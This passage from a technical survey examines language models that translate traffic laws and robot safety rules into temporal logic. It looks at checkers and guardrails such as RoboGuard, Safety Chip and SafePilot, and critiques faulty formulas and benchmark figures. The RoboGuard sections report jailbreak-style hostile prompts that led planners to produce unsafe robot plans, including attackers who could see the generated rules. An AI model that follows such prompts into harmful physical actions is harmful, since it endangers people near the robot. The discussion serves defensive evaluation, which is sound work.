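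Even the second formula needs careful predicates. Suppose the car stops properly and then pulls away, and for one step it is moving but still within a metre of the line. At that step "at_line" is true, so the duty to stop begins again, and the car breaks the rule by entering without a second stop. One cure is to attach the duty to an event that happens only once. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, include such an event in their collection of traffic rules. A car crosses a stop line if the line is in front of it now and is no longer in front of it at the next step. With P for "at some earlier time", the rule becomes

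G ( cross → P[0,5] ( at_line ∧ standstill ) )

so that whenever the car crosses the line, it must have stood still there within the previous five seconds. The time limit excludes a stop that the car made at the same line an hour ago. Plain LTL has no such limits, and Manas and colleagues use metric temporal logic, which adds them.

It is easy to write the wrong connective, as the paper's own formula for crossing a line shows. As printed, the arrow runs only from "cross" to the position of the line, but a definition needs both directions. A program could therefore leave "cross" false for the whole drive and still satisfy the formula while the car drives over every line.

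### What the accuracy figures count

TR2MTL gives a language model an instruction, a list of allowed operators and two worked examples. Each example splits a rule into clauses, turns each clause into a predicate and then joins the predicates. A rule with three speed limits, for example, becomes three predicates joined by "and" inside a single G operator, because the rule has no exceptions. Manas and colleagues tested the method on 50 rules, mostly from German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. An early version of GPT-4 translated 72.91% correctly, compared with 43.75% when the examples left out the reasoning. The 72.91% matches 35 rules out of 48, presumably because two of the 50 served as examples.

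A translation counted as correct if it used the right predicates and had the same meaning as the reference formula, even if it was written differently. The most common errors were wrong connectives, followed by wrong predicates. One rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", where the English "and" has to become a logical "or" because a car can't be at both at once. Of the five models tested, only the two GPT models got this right.

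The rules were also easier to translate than the law. German law requires drivers to go slowly enough to keep the car under control. Before giving the rules to the model, Manas and colleagues replaced such phrases with more definite ones, such as a speed below the limit. This can change the meaning, because a car on ice can be out of control well below the limit. The test therefore measures translation after people have done much of the interpretation.

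Zin and colleagues kept this difficulty by taking their 20 rules from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line, and preserving the courts' phrasing. The model translates the rules into Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules from which the computer derives conclusions. A single prompt takes the model through four stages. The model first lists who must or must not do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. It then describes the scene in prose, including facts the rule takes for granted, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. Next it writes the Prolog code, and finally it presents the result with an explanation.

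With this prompt, GPT-4.1 translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. It translated 12 correctly when given 19 worked examples instead, and 11 when the examples and the rules were both in simplified English. A difference of three or four rules in 20 is weak evidence at best that this prompt is better. A translation counted as correct if human assessors found the code executable and faithful to the rule; partly correct code counted as wrong. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Prolog also has no built-in operators for time, so a rule such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition. This makes Prolog a poor fit for the stop-line rule, which is entirely about the order of events.

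The largest test is in *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), which uses 108 sections of Virginia's driving code that apply to automated cars and nobody had yet translated. These sections average 273 words, while the instructions in a standard benchmark for robots average nine. When four language-model configurations independently translated the same text, they all agreed on the meaning of 87% of the benchmark instructions but only 25% of the laws. High scores on short instructions are therefore weak evidence of how well models translate statutes.

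NeuroSTAR produced a final formula for 107 of the 108 sections. One of these formulas was true of every possible drive and so prohibited nothing. For each of the other 106, a program computed one of the shortest drives that violate the formula. Two people then judged whether that drive would also break the law, and a third settled disagreements. Raters were to answer yes only if they were sure. Of the 106 formulas, 89 (83.9%) passed.

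This is a much weaker test than comparison with a correct formula, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge. In the stop-line example, the faulty formula and the correct one have the same shortest violation, a single step in which the car is at the line and moving, after which the record ends. A rater who looked only at that drive would have to give both formulas the same verdict, although the faulty one lets the car roll into the junction.

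The formula that Saha and colleagues present as a showcase has a similar fault. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. The formula translates the statute's "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" as F, "eventually", which sets no deadline. A car could ignore an ambulance, pull over ten minutes later when the ambulance has already passed, leave again at once, and still satisfy the formula.

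### Catching a wrong formula

The simplest safeguard restricts the model's output to well-formed formulas. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Tool for Joint Generation of Formulas and Functions in Rule-Based Verification*, did this for rules that check digital road maps, for example that a bridge leaves enough clearance over the road below. They gave GPT-4o the grammar of an existing checker and told the model to follow it. The model wrote both the formulas and the code for new predicates, and people reviewed both before use. On 40 artificial maps, the resulting rules found every type of planted defect and raised no false alarms on the defect-free maps. The human review matters because a correct formula is useless if the code for "clearance is sufficient" measures the wrong thing. Checking grammar alone catches few errors. In the TR2MTL test, every formula that GPT-4 produced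 was grammatical, but more than a quarter were wrong.

A satisfiability check detects contradictions, which are formulas that no drive could satisfy. Running it on a formula's negation shows whether the formula is always true, like the empty one from Virginia. The result can depend on the choice of logic. Saha and colleagues give the example of a formula that requires something to happen at every other step. It is satisfiable if drives go on forever, but no finite drive satisfies it, because each occurrence requires another two steps later. Both stop-line formulas pass a satisfiability check.

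An equivalence check is more useful because it compares two translations of the same rule. NeuroSTAR turns each candidate formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that accepts exactly the drives satisfying the formula. Subtracting one automaton from the other leaves the drives that satisfy one formula but not the other. In one such drive for the stop-line formulas, the car rolls over the line and halts in the junction. Anyone who can drive can judge whether that is legal without reading temporal logic.

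In NeuroSTAR, however, other language-model calls decide which of the disputed drives the law permits, and the generators revise their formulas accordingly. People saw example drives only in the final evaluation. Showing them the disputed drives instead of the shortest violations would be a better use of their time, since a disputed drive separates a right formula from a wrong one. The method still can't find an error that all the candidates share. If every generator wrongly writes "eventually", for example, no disagreement remains and the process stops.

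It also can't make up for a missing predicate, which Saha and colleagues found to be the main limitation. A language model had drawn up the list of 352 predicates in advance. Virginia's law on aggressive driving names specific acts such as speeding and following too closely, but the formula became G ( ¬aggressive_driving ). The logic is hard to fault, but all the difficulty is left to whatever program decides when "aggressive_driving" is true.

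### Repair against rules that are already formal

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) checks each new formula against a set of already formalised safety rules. The formula passes if every sequence of events that satisfies it also satisfies the rules, a condition called language inclusion. If it fails, the checker returns a counterexample, one language model explains it, and another rewrites the formula. This repeats until the formula passes, for at most 25 rounds.

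Li and colleagues tried this on 50 navigation tasks written by GPT. Only one of the first drafts complied with the safety rule. Repair produced a formula for 36 tasks, after six rounds on average, and all 36 complied. It produced no formula for the other 14, partly because the checking tools crashed and partly because some tasks had no compliant formula. This method would catch the faulty stop-line formula, but only if the correct one were already among the safety rules.

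Repair can also destroy the meaning of the instruction. Li and colleagues judged 88% of the outputs consistent with the original text. In their worked example, the driver is to go straight for 200 m, which the first draft expresses as F straight_200m. After three rounds of repair, this part reads

F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m

which is true of every drive, because a car either goes straight for 200 m at some point or never does. The instruction has vanished, and no check noticed. Li and colleagues also assume that the safety rules themselves are correct. The one in their experiment is doubtful, since under some conditions it requires the car to be arriving at its destination at every step of the drive, including the first.

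### A statistical bound on translation errors

Unlike these checks, *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that a translation is right. It does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to set how many answers to keep so that the correct one is very probably among them.

The system builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it asks GPT-4o ten times for the next operator or predicate and keeps the answers that appear more often than a set threshold. If only one answer remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, it asks DeepSeek v3 the same question and keeps only the answers that pass the threshold with both models. If more than one still remains, a person chooses.

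The frequency threshold comes from calibration tasks whose correct formulas are known. For each task, the researchers take the lowest frequency with which either model gave the correct answer at any step, and subtract it from 1 to get a score. A high score means that at least one model rarely gave the correct answer at some step. With 200 calibration tasks and a permitted error rate of 5%, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 191st as the limit *q*. For a new task, the system keeps every answer with a frequency of at least 1 − *q*. If the new task comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than *q* is at least 191/201, or just over 95%.

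Let ξ be the instruction, φ the formula the system produces, D the distribution from which tasks come, and α the permitted error rate. The guarantee is

P( φ ≡ ξ ) ≥ 1 − α, for a task drawn at random from D

where φ ≡ ξ means that exactly the same plans satisfy the formula and the instruction. The proof assumes that the calibration tasks and the new task are independent draws from the same distribution D. It also assumes that the system's settings stay the same and that the person always picks the correct answer when it is on offer.

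Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on robot delivery tasks, such as picking up a bottle in one room without entering another. With targets of 95, 97 and 99%, the success rates were 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2%. Two fell slightly short, which is unsurprising with only ten runs of 20 test tasks each. At the 99% target, a person had to help with 4% of the formulas, compared with 36.5% without the second model.

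For traffic law, the sampling assumption is the main obstacle. A new statute is not a random draw from a pool of correctly translated statutes, and legal texts differ greatly in length and difficulty. Even if a 95% guarantee held, it would allow an average of up to five wrong formulas in a code of 100 provisions, probably for the hardest ones. Unlike a robot that misunderstands a single delivery, a car with a wrong traffic rule would repeat the mistake whenever the rule applied.

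The guarantee also depends on a person's judgment of which formula is correct. One instruction in the dataset tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a parcel. This could mean that the robot may deliver the parcel at any time, or only after it reaches the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and counted the second as an error. They note that a user who reads such instructions differently may not get the promised success rate.

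A translation system could instead give no answer when its confidence is low. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that can do this for any translation system. The filter turns the formula back into English, compares the result with the original, and checks whether repeated translations are logically equivalent. It then accepts or withholds the formula. Under a similar sampling assumption, the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong is at most α. The error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than α, because α is a share of all formulas, including withheld ones. If α is 5% and the filter accepts half of all formulas, up to 10% of the accepted ones may be wrong.

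The filter works only if its two signals separate good translations from bad ones. In a test with GPT-5.2 and a logic for continuous signals, each ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both reached about 87% with a smaller model trained for a logic of spatial relations. Both could still miss the faulty stop-line formula, because a model that makes the same mistake every time is consistent, and "the car eventually stops when it is at the line" may look close enough to the original sentence.

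### Vague words, exceptions and conflicts

Some problems remain even with a perfect translator. German drivers must not brake abruptly without a reason, but no dictionary of predicates contains "reason". Counting SanDRA's fallback as a valid reason was sensible, but it was a decision about what the law should mean for an automated car, and a court might decide differently. Zin and colleagues note that lawmakers deliberately use open terms like "reasonable distance" to leave room for judgement. Their language model tended to turn such terms into predicates like "safe_distance", which keep the wording but lack the number a verifier needs for its calculations.

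People can supply the number in several ways. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, researchers who formalised the German duty to keep a "sufficient distance" worked with legal experts and drew on court rulings and the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 72 km/h (20 m/s), the rule of thumb gives 36 m, while the braking formula in SanDRA gives 24.7 m if the vehicle ahead is equally fast. Both readings are defensible, but a car that satisfies one may violate the other. Another group derived thresholds from recordings of human lane changes, so their standard reflects ordinary driving, including any common bad habits.

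Exceptions are easier to translate, as long as the law states them. The words "unless" and "except" each appear in roughly a quarter of the Virginia sections, and NeuroSTAR usually handles them by adding a negated condition, such as "and no officer is directing traffic". An exception to the ban on crossing a solid line might similarly let a driver pass a stalled vehicle with caution. But courts also excuse violations that prevent a greater harm, and nobody can list all of those in advance. Some robot systems avoid a fixed list by having a language model write new rules for each scene.

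Rules can also contradict each other. One of the court-derived rules in the Prolog test forbids a vehicle's cargo from projecting over the solid centre line. Another permits it when the cargo would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and oncoming traffic is safe. The four-stage method translated each rule correctly on its own. A program that contains both without specifying which takes precedence can derive that the same load is both forbidden and allowed. Zin and colleagues found that the generated code did not consistently resolve such conflicts. A satisfiability check on all the rules together can miss them, because it passes if the rules are compatible on at least one possible drive.

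The usual response is to rank the rules. The ranking, called a rulebook, lets a car break a less important rule when that is the only way to obey a more important one. At the junction in Göppingen, SanDRA's verifier could have accepted firm braking in the lane if safe distance had ranked above the rule against abrupt braking.

Somebody still has to choose the ranking. One proposal places ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and traffic law above customs such as taking turns when two lanes merge. Ranking also weakens what the verifier can prove, from the car never breaking a rule to the car breaking one only when it must do so to obey a more important rule.

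## Letting a language model write a robot's safety rules

A traffic rule applies on every road, so someone can translate it into a formula once, correct it and use it for years. Rules for robots in homes and offices are harder to write in advance. "Do not harm anyone" applies in every building, but the rooms and objects it puts off limits depend on who and what is there. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a language model writes new formulas for each scene and an ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against them.

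### From a general rule to a formula about one room

RoboGuard protects against a language-model planner, which turns the user's request into a list of actions, such as driving to a region or inspecting an object. A second language model, the rule writer, receives the designer's general rules, a description of the robot's possible actions, and the scene model, a graph of the regions and objects the robot has mapped. Lines in the graph show which regions connect and where each object is. In the main tests, the designer's rules were to respect privacy, harm no one, and avoid hazardous areas.

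The rule writer never sees the user's request. Users can sometimes talk a language model into ignoring its training, and this is much harder if the model receives no text from them. The rule writer takes the general rules one at a time and gives a reason for each formula. In one published example, there is a person in a region called "ground_21", and the model writes

G ¬goto(ground_21)

because driving there could cause a collision. The same scene contains a hammer, a drill and a knife, and the model forbids the robot to inspect any of them. It also forbids inspecting the three people in the scene, to protect their privacy.

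The predicates in these formulas are the robot's actions. A plan is already a list of actions, so it is simple to check. However, the route between two permitted regions may still pass through a forbidden one.

Hiding the request also makes the rules too broad, because the rule writer has to forbid anything in the scene that might be harmful, whatever the user wants. Under the formula above, the robot can't bring the person in ground_21 a glass of water or help a carpenter look for the hammer.

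### Checking a plan for two rooms

Ravichandran and colleagues illustrate the predicates with a robot that has one action, goto, and a map of two regions. Suppose a person is in region_2 and the rule writer produces G ¬goto(region_2). The planner outputs a plan to visit region_1 and then region_2.

RoboGuard joins all the generated formulas with "and" into a single formula, φ_safe, and converts it into an automaton, which needs only two states here. The automaton starts in the accepting state "intact" and stays there as long as the robot goes only to region_1. The action goto(region_2) moves the automaton to "broken", a non-accepting state it cannot leave.

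| Step | Action | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(region_1) | intact | intact |
| 2 | goto(region_2) | intact | broken |

The plan ends in "broken", so RoboGuard rejects it. Adding a return to region_1 wouldn't help, because the automaton can't leave "broken". If the planner had proposed only the visit to region_1, the plan would have ended in "intact" and the robot would have carried it out unchanged.

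After a rejection, the algorithm returns φ_safe in place of the plan. The robot may then do anything that satisfies φ_safe, such as following a shortened plan in which it visits region_1 and stops, or staying where it is. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this step as following the original plan as closely as safety allows, and they base it on an earlier method for reconciling conflicting specifications. But the algorithm as printed has no step that would choose the shortened plan over doing nothing. In the published examples, the only outcome is a verdict that the plan is unsafe.

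### What the theorem covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking module always provides a control plan that is safe according to φ_safe, whatever plan the planner proposes. As in the sorting example, nobody has to trust the planner, and the guarantee holds even if the planner follows a malicious request.

The theorem doesn't require φ_safe to describe safety correctly. If the rule writer returned no formulas, every plan would pass and the theorem would still be true. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on how well the generated formula matches the designer's idea of safety. A plan that satisfies φ_safe also has to exist. If φ_safe contains only prohibitions, the robot can always satisfy it by doing nothing. But if one formula required a visit to region_2 and another forbade it, no plan would satisfy both.

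The published example contains a good illustration of this gap. To keep the robot from blocking a doorway, the rule writer produced

G ( goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1) )

and explained that the robot must leave immediately after going there. But F sets no deadline, as in the Virginia formula about emergency vehicles. The predicate causes a further problem, because it describes an action and not a position. Suppose the robot drives into the doorway and its next action is to answer a question. At that step "goto(doorway_1)" is false, so the formula is satisfied, although the robot is still standing in the doorway. This is unlikely to be a one-off slip, since the rule writer's instructions recommend this pattern for rules about blocking.

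Another formula in the example forbids going to "construction_1", but the region where one of the people is standing is named "construction_area_1". If both names refer to the same place, the formula has no effect, because no plan will contain the wrong name. A separate formula about the person happens to keep the robot out. A simple program could catch such errors by checking every name in the formulas against the map.

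### How well the generated rules worked

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven harmful behaviours, including driving into people, blocking exits and entering restricted areas. They phrased each behaviour in ten ways and tried all 70 requests in three environments (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), randomly adding and removing regions and objects. This gave 210 trials for each prompting method. GPT-4o was both the planner and the rule writer.

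When the researchers asked for the harmful behaviour directly, the planner complied in only 1.3% of trials even without RoboGuard. They therefore also used hostile prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. These produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it (about five in 210). When the attacker could also see the map and the generated formulas, the rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%. All the safe tasks still succeeded.

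In the office environments, removing the rule writer's step-by-step reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. Making the model's output more random as well raised the rate to 25.7%, but the same randomness had no effect when the model reasoned first.

The researchers also ran RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. They used five phrasings of each behaviour, for 35 trials in total. With hostile prompts, the unguarded robot carried out the behaviour in all 35 trials and the guarded robot in none. Zero failures in 35 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and the simulated scenes were harder. In one run the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, the rule writer added a formula that stopped it from driving to the person's location.

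The checking module enforces whatever formulas it receives, so the remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. Some involved rules about the order of events. Others involved objects with more than one use, such as a hammer, which the model had to treat as a possible weapon as well as a tool. It did forbid inspecting the hammer in the example above, so it can identify this risk but doesn't do so every time.

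The perfect score on safe tasks is less informative than it looks, because none of them required the robot to approach a person or fetch a tool. They included inspecting a plant, finding a place to sit and counting chairs. In a separate disaster-response test, the robot did have to assess people, but the designers replaced the three general rules with two, about not obstructing first responders and avoiding hazards. The robot completed the safe tasks, and unsafe plans fell from 97.5% to 2.5%. Designers can conveniently adapt the system by editing a sentence or two, but this change removed the rule against harming people, which probably made it easier for the robot to approach them.

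### Results from other research groups

Two other groups have since compared RoboGuard with their own systems, and it did worse in their tests. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the 70 harmful requests. Four harmful plans passed when GPT-4o wrote the rules, and seven passed with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2026. The researchers traced every harmful plan that passed to a wrong formula, and the theorem held in every case. In a kitchen scene, for example, the rule-writing model produced G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning the oven *off*, so a plan that left the oven running with its door open passed.

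In another scene, the rules prohibited switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not unplugging it and carrying it away. They also required the detector to end up on a closet shelf, which was the goal of the harmful request. The rule writer isn't supposed to receive that request, so the comparison may not have separated the two models as strictly as the original did.

Taheri and colleagues also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which combine harmless tasks with a harmful one. RoboGuard accepts or rejects a plan as a whole, so it handled only 16 of the instructions correctly. The researchers' own system, RuleGraph, drops the harmful part and plans the rest. It handled 81 correctly and let no harmful plan through. But a language model judges RuleGraph's plans against rules written in prose, so the final check has no formal guarantee.

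RoboGuard did worse still in the other comparison, by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. It authorised 39 of 100 unsafe commands, blocked 21 of 83 safe ones, and authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator. Many of these hazards are less obvious than driving into somebody. For instance, if a user asks the robot to bring a bottle to a person in the bedroom, the danger depends on what is in the bottle, which the command doesn't specify. The comparison may also be unfair, because Obi and colleagues describe RoboGuard's rules as written in advance, although the system is designed to generate them from the scene. Even so, the results suggest that the 2.3% depends heavily on which hazards the test includes.

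### The Safety Chip: people approve the rules first

An earlier system relied less on the language model. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), Yang, Raman and colleagues had people state the constraints in English before the robot started work, for example that it must turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book. A language model translated each constraint into temporal logic, and an expert checked the formula. While the robot worked, an automaton tracked each action, blocked any that would violate a constraint, and gave the planner the reason.

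Yang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, each with up to five constraints. One set of tests constrained only the order and number of visits to four rooms. The other also constrained the use of objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. Each table cell gives the result for the rooms and then for the objects.

| System | Runs without a violation (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
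|---|---|---|
| Planner without the constraints | 38 / 30 | 90 / 94 |
| Constraints in the planner's prompt | 56 / 56 | 100 / 100 |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 84 / 94 | 76 / 88 |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 100 / 100 | 98 / 98 |

Putting the constraints in the prompt helped, but the planner still broke them in almost half the runs. Expert review removed the remaining violations and raised the number of completed tasks, because wrong formulas had been blocking harmless actions. Tests on a real Spot, a four-legged robot, used up to ten constraints per task. The Safety Chip had no violations, while the planner with constraints in its prompt violated at least one constraint in every run with more than five.

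These perfect scores cover only the constraints people thought of. A robot with a Safety Chip will not pick up the phone if somebody has forbidden it, but it will pick up a hammer for anyone unless the designers thought to add a rule about hammers.

### How reliable is the review?

The Safety Chip paper itself contains a formula that a reviewer should have corrected. One illustration translates the instruction not to pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge as

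¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)

The formula has a freezer in place of the fridge. Its "until" is also too strong, as in the driveway example, because it requires the robot to put the salmon away even if nobody wants the pie. Other formulas in the paper use "weak until", a variant without this requirement.

Yang and colleagues argue that checking a formula is easier than writing one. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of common misunderstandings of LTL, supports this: participants made more errors when translating English into formulas than in the study's other tasks. But checking is still hard. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people whether a set of temporal-logic constraints would guarantee a win in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They tended to approve the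 constraints, and when the constraints allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident. Presenting the constraints as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

RoboGuard's formulas are mostly much shorter than the ones in that experiment. Most people could learn to read G ¬goto(ground_21) in a few minutes. But the list changes with the map and the robot uses it immediately, so a person can review it only afterwards. The written reasons help with that review, but even plausible reasons don't show whether a rule is missing.

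### New situations or reviewed rules

The argument for generating rules on the spot is that robots encounter situations nobody anticipated. The best evidence comes from *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026), which presents CORE, a successor to RoboGuard that derives rules from camera images. CORE can infer, for instance, that a row of traffic cones closes off an area, even though a robot could easily drive between them. In simulation, it prevented 93.3% of unsafe tasks, compared with 16.6% when a language model had to write the rules before deployment, without seeing the place.

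Fixed rules can work well when they suit the scene. A version of CORE that received the correct rules for each scene in advance prevented 96.6%, slightly more than CORE itself. CORE's advantage over the fixed rules comes from knowing the place, and a person who knows the warehouse could also write the rule about cones. But a person can't write rules for every warehouse, or for a spill that happened a minute ago. In some of CORE's failures, the model detected the hazard too late to stop the robot. CORE's guarantee is therefore probabilistic. At least 90% of journeys should be safe if the researchers have estimated the model's detection rate correctly.

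Another option is to write fixed rules in general terms and leave them in prose. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) puts lists of safety rules in a model's prompt and uses a program to amend the rules to make them more general. Anyone can read such a list, but no verifier enforces it. In the Safety Chip tests, a planner with the constraints in its prompt still broke them often.

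In SafeGate, which Obi and colleagues compared with RoboGuard, people write the general rules as formal templates for known types of hazard, with blanks for the objects involved. A language model looks for hazards in the command and the scene, picks the matching templates and fills in the blanks. If it finds a hazard that has no template, the system asks a person to add one instead of letting the model invent a formula. People can therefore review the logic before the model applies it.

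In the researchers' own benchmark, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. The same people designed the templates and the test, which probably improved the results. SafeGate requested clarification or a new template for only 28% of the ambiguous commands, less often than its design suggests. It can also miss a hazard, in which case it doesn't look for a template or ask anyone about it.

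*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a study of language models that direct humanoid robots, recommends that ordinary code, rather than a language model, enforce hard limits that have an unambiguous trigger. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for separate safety layers that engineers can verify and update independently, because fixed constraints don't cover open-ended settings and checks on plans often assume a complete specification.

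RoboGuard's design would make such a combination easy. Its check already joins formulas with "and", so the designers could add a reviewed formula ψ and check every plan against

ψ ∧ φ_safe

Any plan that satisfies this satisfies ψ, whatever the rule writer produces. The theorem's guarantee would then cover a formula that people have read, and the generated rules could add restrictions but not cancel reviewed ones.

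The rule writer's rules could still conflict with ψ. Suppose ψ requires the robot to turn the oven off before leaving the kitchen, and the rule writer again produces G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning it off. If the oven is on, no plan that leaves the kitchen satisfies both formulas, so the robot has to stay there. That is better than approving the harmful plan, but the oven is still on, so the system needs to alert a person who can turn it off.

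## Repairing plans that fail the check

RoboGuard accepts or rejects a plan as a whole, so one bad step can leave the user's entire task undone. A system can instead send the plan back to the language model with the reason for the rejection and ask for a better one. In *SafePilot*, Xu, Liu and Kong (2026) built such a loop for robots and vehicles.

### One round of repair

The user gives SafePilot a task in a fixed format and a set of rules in English. Some rules are attribute-based, which means they concern the state in which an action takes place, such as a rule that a robot arm must be empty before it picks up a block. SafePilot expresses these rules in first-order logic, which has quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") but no operators for time, and checks them with a program called Z3. It expresses rules about the order of events as LTL formulas, which a program called Spot turns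 into automata. A language model translates both kinds of rule, and an expert reviews the translations once for each set of rules.

In one published example, an arm has to rearrange six blocks. Block 2 lies on block 3, block 4 lies on block 1, and block 1 lies on block 6. The arm has to put block 5 on block 3, block 1 on block 2, and block 6 on block 4. The language model's first plan picked up block 5 and stacked it on block 3, where block 2 still lay. The next prompt included the plan up to this point and a note that step 2 violated the precondition for stacking. The model then wrote a new twelve-step plan, which passed the check.

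The feedback mentioned only the first error, but the third step was also impossible because it lifted block 1 while block 4 was on top of it. The model corrected both errors at once here, but in other cases each error may need a separate round of feedback.

The model rewrites the whole plan every time a plan fails the check. The Safety Chip instead keeps the steps it has approved and continues from there, but Xu and colleagues point out that those steps may lead to a position from which the goal is unreachable.

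Another example concerns a driver who has to reach cities F and G but must visit C and D before G. The formula is

G ( ¬g U ( c ∧ d ) )

where the first G means "always" and the small letters mean that the driver has already been to that city. (If they meant "is there now", the driver would have to be in C and D at once.) The first plan left out D. After one round of feedback, the model produced a valid route of eleven moves. Nine would have been enough, but no rule required a short route.

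### Splitting hard tasks

Before planning, SafePilot estimates how difficult the task is for the language model. It averages the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer and compares the average with a threshold the user sets. This takes little computation, but the model can assign high probabilities to a wrong answer.

If the average is too low, SafePilot splits the goal at its logical connectives, so "reach F and G" becomes two sub-tasks. It plans them in order, starting each from the state where the previous one ended. If a sub-task keeps failing, SafePilot replans the previous one to get a different starting state. The verifier checks each partial plan and then the combined plan. If the combined plan fails, for instance because a later step undoes an earlier one, SafePilot uses the partial plans as worked examples in a prompt for the whole task.

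Xu and colleagues tested the system on 50 problems with 5 to 13 blocks and 50 with 7 to 15 cities. They allowed 20 rounds of repair and three failures per sub-task. They report success rates only as bar charts, which show that the full system solved the most problems, followed by a version that didn't split tasks and then by one whose only feedback to the model was that its plan was invalid. A single attempt almost never succeeded when there were many blocks. The full system also got worse as the number of blocks grew, because splitting the goal doesn't reduce the number of blocks in the scene. Splitting also helped in *Soteria* (2026), a system for software agents, where 65 plans passed verification with sub-plans and 38 without.

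Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, report results for SafePilot with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on 200 problems from four domains. The model solved 1% of them alone and 25% with SafePilot, after an average of 4.13 attempts, but it still solved none in two of the domains. After the researchers trained the model on verified plans, it solved 95.5% alone and 97.5% with SafePilot, after an average of 1.16 attempts. Training the model therefore raised its success rate far more than adding the repair loop did.

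Newer models may need few repairs. In the same paper, GPT-5.2 solved all 48 difficult problems in each of two domains. But it took an average of 102 seconds per problem, which is acceptable for a robot arm that can wait but too slow for a car in traffic.

### Does the loop end?

SafePilot stops prompting the model when it reaches the limit and then reports a failure. Xu and colleagues say they guarantee that any plan the system returns is correct, but not that it will return one.

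The procedure for splitting tasks is less certain to end. Suppose the first sub-task is to reach F and the second is to reach a city that has no road to it. The second fails three times, so the system goes back and plans the first again. The first succeeds, which resets its own failure count to zero. But the second has already used up its attempts, so the system goes back again, and this can repeat forever. The text describes a limit on these repetitions, but the algorithm as printed never counts them. Counting them against that limit would fix the problem.

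In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) analyse how many attempts a four-stage loop for verifying software needs. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ > 0, the loop eventually finishes with probability 1 and takes 4/δ attempts on average. By the same reasoning, a one-stage loop takes 1/δ attempts on average. If δ is 0.1, the average is ten attempts, but 12% of tasks would still be unsolved after 20.

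The theorem assumes that δ stays the same across attempts. Dantas and colleagues' 90,000 trials were simulations that built in this assumption, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real language models. If no valid plan exists, δ is zero. A model can also repeat the same mistake. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a study of language models that repair software tests, 3 of 10 groups of tests never reached a working version. The models' only feedback was the result of rerunning the test.

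More specific feedback can raise δ considerably, although the best figures come from outside robotics. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model's final answers were right 58.5% of the time when it was told only that an answer was wrong. Naming the violated requirement raised this to 80%, and adding a counterexample raised it to 98.5%. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), the model solved 27 of 30 tasks within four turns when it received detailed counterexamples and 7 when it received only error messages.

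A verifier can also list the commands permitted at the point of failure. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) describes a model that tried to open an already open chest in a text game. The feedback identified the failed command and listed the permitted ones, and the model's next plan worked.

### Which side is wrong?

In SafePilot, an expert has approved the rules, so when a plan breaks a rule, the plan has to change. If language models write both the plan and the rules and nobody reviews them, either could be wrong.

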